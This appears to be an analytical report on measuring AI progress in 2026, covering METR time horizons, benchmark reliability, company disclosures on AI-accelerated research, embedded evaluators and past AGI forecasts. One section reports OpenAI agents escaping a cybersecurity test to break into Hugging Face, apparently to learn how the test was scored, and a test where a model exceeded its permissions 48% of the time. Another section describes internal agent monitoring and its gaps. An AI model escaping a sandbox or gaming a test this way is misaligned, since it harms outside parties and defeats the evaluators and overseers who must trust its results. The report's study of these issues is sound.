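| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unmet |
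| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little human help | Unmet |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little human help | Unmet |
| Make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery with little human help | Arguably met |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Close to met |

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on video games, though its games are simpler than commercial ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. For code, Rein (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that AI can already do some programming tasks that would take a person weeks. This doesn't show that AI can do such tasks reliably, though very few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug.

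The verdict on scientific discovery depends on whether the judges count mathematics as science. If they do, AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a strong candidate. The main evidence for the last task is the proof code that came with many of OpenAI's October manuscripts, but the task covers any proof, including long ones in obscure fields.

Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning quality, and Brundage can't win without completing at least one of them. He also gave such generous odds that he would need a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even on average. In early 2025 the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Mathematical results from 2026 have improved his chances by making the hardest condition look achievable.

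Winning the bet would not prove AGI, because the wording refers to "AI systems" and Brundage could apparently win with one system that writes briefs and another that proves theorems. *2025 in AI predictions* records a separate forecast in which Marcus used a stricter standard, predicting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

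A fixed set of questions stops being informative once models answer nearly all of them correctly. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve, which can be written as:

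chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that best fit each model's results. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 2.5-hour task, a 50% chance at 10 hours and a 20% chance at 40 hours.

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, and a model may always succeed on some and always fail on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would have seen it fail every time, even though those tasks were supposedly within its reach. The horizon measures how long a task takes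 a person, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish a task several times faster.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

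METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported by The Information and relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* adds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The table is consistent with that rate, since going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over five doublings and the two models are about 18 months apart.

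### Too few long tasks

The newest time horizons are the least certain. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

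*How to game the METR plot* had already criticized the test for having only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models fail fewer tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less.

A steady doubling of the time horizon may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

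The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that measuring the models' abilities was becoming more difficult. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models may also be improving quickly at judgement, but from a much lower level.

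### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph, which some people treat as the best evidence that AGI is close, is worth almost nothing. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, the environment changes only when the AI changes it, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and no other people are involved. METR had already listed these differences and rated how messy each task was. On the messier half, none of the models in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are now old, but the November results on judgement suggest that Witkin was right to expect models to have trouble with messy tasks.

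His second objection concerns the human times. METR found its specialists largely through its staff's professional contacts, and each task had only about three successful attempts. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. But METR also paid bonuses, which weaken his point. On a task that took three hours on average, at $100 an hour, the fastest person got an extra $300. Someone who finished an hour sooner lost $100 in wages, so working faster was worthwhile if it raised their chance of being fastest by more than about 33 percentage points.

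Witkin's point about expertise is better supported. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside specialists. If that ratio also holds for longer tasks, an experienced insider would need about two to eight hours for the 40-hour tasks that Astra completes on half of its attempts. METR itself says to read its task lengths as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. A firm that compares a model with its best long-serving employee will therefore be less impressed than someone reading the graph.

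Defenders reply that a constant error would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the error may not be constant, because expertise may save more time on long tasks. He also points out that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be "enormous".

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible error shared by all the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's task lengths also leave out people who tried and failed, which makes some tasks look easier than they are. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so this bias runs in the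 opposite direction from the one Witkin describes.

One of Witkin's worries remains, which is that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Otherwise the reanalysis suggests that the graph is a reasonable guide to the pace of progress on software tasks but a poor guide to the exact length of task a model can handle. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared. In a January 2026 post on the method's limitations, published by METR (2026), one of the graph's main authors agreed that many people overstate its precision but stood by the core results. In the discussion at Transformer, Witkin acknowledged that the graph could persuade someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all.

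### Peak ability and everyday work

Tests often give models better conditions than customers do. METR first tries each model on a small practice set, chooses the software that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Few customers would spend so much or adjust the settings so carefully. Tests can therefore reveal abilities that ordinary users never see, so they are better evidence of whether a capability exists than customers' impressions are.

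Independent tests are worse evidence on whether a firm can leave the model to do a job. A test states the goal at the start, but a client may not know what they want until they see a first draft they dislike. The facts can also change halfway through a real project, for example when a colleague leaves or the budget falls.

Reliability over months is the hardest thing to test. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because estimating one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even 99% may not be enough, since an assistant that avoided serious mistakes on 99% of days would still make two or three in a 250-day working year.

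Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between models' performance on tests and at work. He calculates that the 80%-success time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. But he extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general capability index, and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The gap is probably real but smaller than he calculates.

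### Memorised answers, coaching and cheating

A high score can also come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The simplest case is contamination, when the model's training data included the answers. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its largest source. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had tasks that were themselves public.

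Keeping the tasks secret, as ARC Prize does with its hidden games, prevents a model from memorising them, but a company can still build thousands of similar games and train the model on those. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student may learn something, but their score rises more than their general ability. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from this kind of training, because they can't see its training data.

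Some benchmarks are faulty. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported Epoch AI's latest reviews of other people's benchmarks. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four because their creators had published too little information.

Models also cheat on tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran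 the test itself, and a model that never cheats on one test may still cheat on others.

Testers have to look for cheating, because undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This is partly why an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. When Astra had a sandbox where it could run its own code, ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to escape.

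### Who pays and who gets access

A test can be independent of a company in some ways and not in others. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself and published its testing software. But Astra's higher score depended on features that OpenAI had argued for publicly in July, and OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". OpenAI also paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, the test on which Astra scored 97.6%, and has had access to many of its problems. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but it is a reason to check who ran each test and to give more weight to results on problems the company couldn't have seen.

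Testers also choose which models to cover, or others choose for them. METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because its staff is limited and may skip a release. In mid-2026 the chart lacked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Willison noticed that Astra's main rival, Anthropic's Fable 5, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result when Astra's score appeared, so nobody could say how far ahead Astra was.

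When testers assess work inside a company, the company decides what they see and what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's public chart includes only public models, so it omits the internal OpenAI model that produced October's mathematical results, although a model like that is more relevant than Astra to the claim that superintelligence is close.

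## What the companies report from their own use

AI companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and much of that use is for building the next models. If AI is speeding up AI research, their staff will notice first, and outsiders depend on what the companies disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about automated research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic and OpenAI have released much more since June 2026, and Anthropic has let outsiders check part of it.

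### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives the date when staff got access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and the later date of its release. In March, Anthropic was already polling its researchers about their work with the model. It published the system card, the document that accompanies a release, in April, so staff had access at least a few weeks before customers did.

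Companies have revealed other models without releasing them. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October but did not release the model that wrote them, and an internal Claude model found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm ten days later. Such cases give only a minimum for the gap between internal and public models, because outsiders usually learn that a model exists when the company has something to announce. Even a short lead matters at the current pace, because METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Staff whose model is that far ahead of the public one can give it tasks twice as long.

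Companies can also get more out of a model they have already released than ordinary users can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times the computing power that ordinary users get. The figure is loose, but a subscriber who runs one agent for an hour learns little about what thousands of copies could do in a week.

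Leaving out internal models also makes progress look slower. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. In its system card for a recent Haiku model, Anthropic estimated its rate of improvement at about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Adding newer internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9 times.

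### What Anthropic measured in its own staff

The best-known figure in Anthropic's essay is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad them. But staff also use Claude to write code they would never have written by hand. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on those fixes,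 as with METR's "Cadillac tasks", so the company did not save four years of work.

The poll comes closer to measuring useful output. In March Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded much of the extra code that AI makes easy to produce. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

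METR (2026) was harsher about a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, judging in its May review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The March poll was a different survey, but the calibration problem applies to it too.

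Anthropic also estimated that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, where even the engineer may not know what the answer should look like, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. This judge can detect a mistake that an engineer objects to, but probably not one that is discovered only after the session. The rate also changes when staff give Claude a different mix of work.

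Anthropic runs a test on every new model that is scored by measured speed rather than by a judge. Claude gets the code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs should not be expected to become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is still sound, and it shows a very large improvement in a year.

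Choosing what to try next is harder to score. In Anthropic's study of 129 wrong turns by researchers, the Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote in the essay.

The two results can be combined. Suppose that a share p of all research decisions resemble the 129 and the rest resemble the 127. Claude's suggestion would then be better in this proportion of cases:

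0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

This reaches one half only when p is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in about two out of three decisions before Claude's choices were better more than half the time. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, but Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. Claude was therefore probably still the worse judge overall in early 2026. It could still help them, since they can ignore its suggestions.

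The essay compares the Claude agents with two human researchers who worked on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while the researchers closed 23%. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while the researchers had about a week. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

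### What the figures would look like without faster research

Most of these figures could look much the same even if Anthropic's research were no faster than in 2024. Engineers with a fast code generator would still merge far more code. The success rate and the stopwatch test measure what Claude can do, so they would be the same even if the company's progress depended on something else, such as computing power or good ideas. Staff would probably still report a gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did even though AI was slowing them down. Each figure is some evidence of faster research, but none measures it.

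Anthropic's statements show that the amount of code, staff output and the pace of research can diverge widely. In spring 2026, its engineers were merging eight times as much code and its researchers were reporting four times the output. Yet that April, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

A rough calculation helps connect the three. It assumes that coding and a researcher's other work matter equally, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that a researcher's output is the square root of their product. The pace of research then follows from Tadepalli's formula, in which it is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 if computing power for experiments stays the same.

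| Increase in useful code | Increase in staff output | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The top row fits Anthropic's spring figures if half of the new code was padding or of little use. A true fourfold rise in staff output would multiply the pace by about 2.1 under the same formula. That pace is hard to reconcile with the April system card, which is another reason to think the poll's answers were too high.

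The bottom row covers Anthropic's October prospectus. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. That is more than a fivefold rise from the June figure in one quarter, although Anthropic may not have counted code in the same way both times. The rise from 80% to 90% in the share of code written by Claude may also be partly due to a change in definition, because Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90% or more before June by including scripts and experimental code.

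METR, whose staff arrived at Anthropic in August, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. If research had sped up in proportion to code, Anthropic would have made more than five times as much progress in the summer as in the spring. Either most of the extra code contributed very little to research, or something other than coding was holding the researchers back. Anthropic had named one such bottleneck in June, when it wrote that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it.

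A company can avoid many of these problems by publishing how fast its models improve. In November OpenAI published its pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's curve. Measuring the loss doesn't require a rater to decide what counts as success, and engineers can't lower it by merging more code. If research hadn't sped up, the loss should have kept falling at about its old rate unless the company used more computing power. However, pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning.

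### The research automation index

In September Anthropic tried a more systematic way to track how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that grades the company's research and development work by Claude's part in it. The index builds on a list by Epoch AI, which divided a frontier AI company's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it.

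Claude assigns the ratings on Anthropic's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The table is calculated from the results in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026).

| Level | Claude's part in the work | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully autonomous | 0% |
| 4 | Leads, under human supervision | 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates | More than 64% |
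| 0 to 2 | From none to something less than collaboration | Less than 10% |

In February Claude had led under 1% of the work. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a change that large in six months, but the exact share is much less certain. Deciding whether Claude collaborated or led requires judgement, and a slightly more generous rater could move a large part of the 64% just below that line up a level. Claude may also give too much credit to the kind of work it does. 박정환 writes that outsiders would need two things to check the index, a method that all companies share and a third party or another company's model to test the rater.

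The share also depends on how much weight each piece of work gets. If the 26% once took 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same staff could produce about 35% more (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led quick jobs, and supervising Claude still takes staff time. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't measure how much faster that has become.

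*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects, because AI could take over a quarter of the work without speeding up progress if people spent the time they saved checking the AI's output. These effects include whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the R&D process.

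The most informative result in the index is that no work reached level 5, the top of the scale. If AI were already building its successors without people, some of the work should have reached that level, so the result is good evidence that full recursive self-improvement had not begun at Anthropic by August. But the result is a poor basis for predicting when it will begin. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the index that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. He could base the first date on the rise in work led by Claude, but he had no trend in fully autonomous work on which to base the second.

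Anthropic published figures on oversight and computing power alongside the index. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform in August. Monitoring software covered all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. In one week of July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research that AI led. A single week is a small sample, which Anthropic could easily address by publishing the same figures every month.

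### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

On 6 September, three days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and decided that it had passed. But the definition is modest, and the claim is believable given METR's estimate that Astra can often finish a task of about a working week.

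OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reports that its researchers already use several agents at once, write code faster and run more experiments, and that the agents succeed more often at harder work. It adds that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

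By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that this isn't equivalent to three extra researchers per person. If three agents spend a day on the same bug and only one fixes it, that still counts as three agent-workdays. The figure is good evidence that researchers find agents worth running, but very weak evidence of how much they speed up the research.

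Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of how far automation had gone inside a leading company. It also noted OpenAI's admission that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have left out that admission, but including it doesn't make the post's numbers more accurate.

Google DeepMind is harder to compare. Naam included a figure for Google when he estimated how long a task AI can handle in companies' own work, and METR says it has piloted risk assessments with several companies, including Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't use either to measure how much faster Google's research has become, so a claim that the whole industry is speeding up rests mainly on evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

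### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI made in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

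The AI evaluators depend on the company's permission, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can compel the bank to answer. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

METR has already published one assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

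The main public evidence comes from scores on Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose in the previous year and a half.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
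| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Without any speed-up, the estimate should have been near 1. Nearly all the ways of doing the analysis put it above 1, some well above and others only slightly, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain. METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Newer models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

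METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which matches the middle row of the calculation above. The match may be a coincidence, since both numbers are rough. METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to that.

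The assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Both findings concern progress on well-specified tasks, and faster progress on such tasks may not lead to broad ability. METR is unsure how far the benchmark gains carry over to the wider world.

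METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports was perhaps the most useful thing it did. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the actual speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

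In this case the public wording suggested a lower figure than the private estimate, though people who distrust AI companies usually expect them to exaggerate what their models can do. A high number may attract investors, while a low one keeps a company further from the limits in its own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

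Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions were broad if they removed most of what the evaluators found informative.

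Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR did not confirm the 6% that the company reported for a week in July. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

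METR's published work on OpenAI covers the agents' attack on Hugging Face and gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents, so there is no comparable outside estimate of OpenAI's pace. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report, which would let them examine the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

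## How much weight a company's forecast deserves

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was progressing in October 2026. Nobody can yet inspect a company's progress in 2028 that way, so claims about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive rest partly on the judgement of the people who make them. Many of those people have made forecasts before, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check how accurate they were.

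### Forecasts that have come due

Each forecast in the table below is judged by whether the event had happened by the deadline, with the forecaster's words taken in their ordinary sense. Hedges such as "may" and "plausible" are ignored, because a forecast that something may happen can't turn out wrong. This is a little harsh on Sam Altman, who used both.

Altman made his remarks about a research intern in an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The revenue forecast comes from a survey discussed by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast about AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, surveyed experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) in 2022,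 and has polled a standing panel of AI experts since 2025.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly met |
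| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No single system can do more than four of his ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
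| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
| Forecasters surveyed in early 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $16 billion a year | End of 2025 | Too low, at about $30 billion |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2025 | 23% chance of the fastest of three scenarios for AI | End of 2030 | Open |

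Nearly four years passed between Musk's two missed forecasts, but his deadline moved by only nine months. He may have been far too early without putting the date off every year, which people often accuse him of doing.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but his forecast failed even at Anthropic, where Claude still wrote only about 80% of merged code in May 2026. The agents Altman predicted did join the workforce in 2025, mostly as programmers, but few companies could point to a material change in output by December. The intern forecast is the only clear success, and the only one that OpenAI or Anthropic could meet without anyone else's cooperation.

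The forecasters of 2022 made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts scored 0.84. One question isn't much of a record, but both groups also underestimated AI's results on three benchmarks in the same tournament.

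Marcus correctly predicted that AI would fall short of his list of tasks in 2025, though this was a safer forecast than it sounds because several of the tasks require prize-winning work. The sceptics who said after GPT-5 that progress had more or less stopped were much less accurate. METR's time horizon for the best public model has since risen from a little over two hours to about a working week.

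*AI 2027* falls in between. Its authors graded it in early 2026 and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. The scenario was too fast, but it was far more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been.

This short list of famous forecasts probably makes company leaders look worse than their full record would, because journalists prefer to repeat bold forecasts. Still, company leaders expected other people's workplaces to change much sooner than they did, while outside forecasters underestimated how fast test scores and even revenue would rise. These errors are a reason to assume a later date than the company gives, especially when the forecast depends on customers, but not to assume that the company is wrong about the direction of change.

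### Why timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. They had just seen o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length. At that time forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, but a year later they expected it in November 2033.

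80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the delay. Many people in the industry had hoped that a model trained on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, would also become good at messier work. The reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. An employee of one AI company said this result had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one way that progress could have been unexpectedly fast.

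The gains also required a lot of computing. More than two thirds of the improvement seems to have come from giving models longer to think. There were enough chips to go from no thinking time to a minute, but not enough in the world to go to 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Training by reinforcement also yields very little information for the computing it uses, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, estimated that this training might be only a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text.

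The *AI 2027* team's first model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Because of this, some of the help that AI gives researchers only keeps progress at its old pace. Correcting the omission pushed the team's dates back by one to two years.

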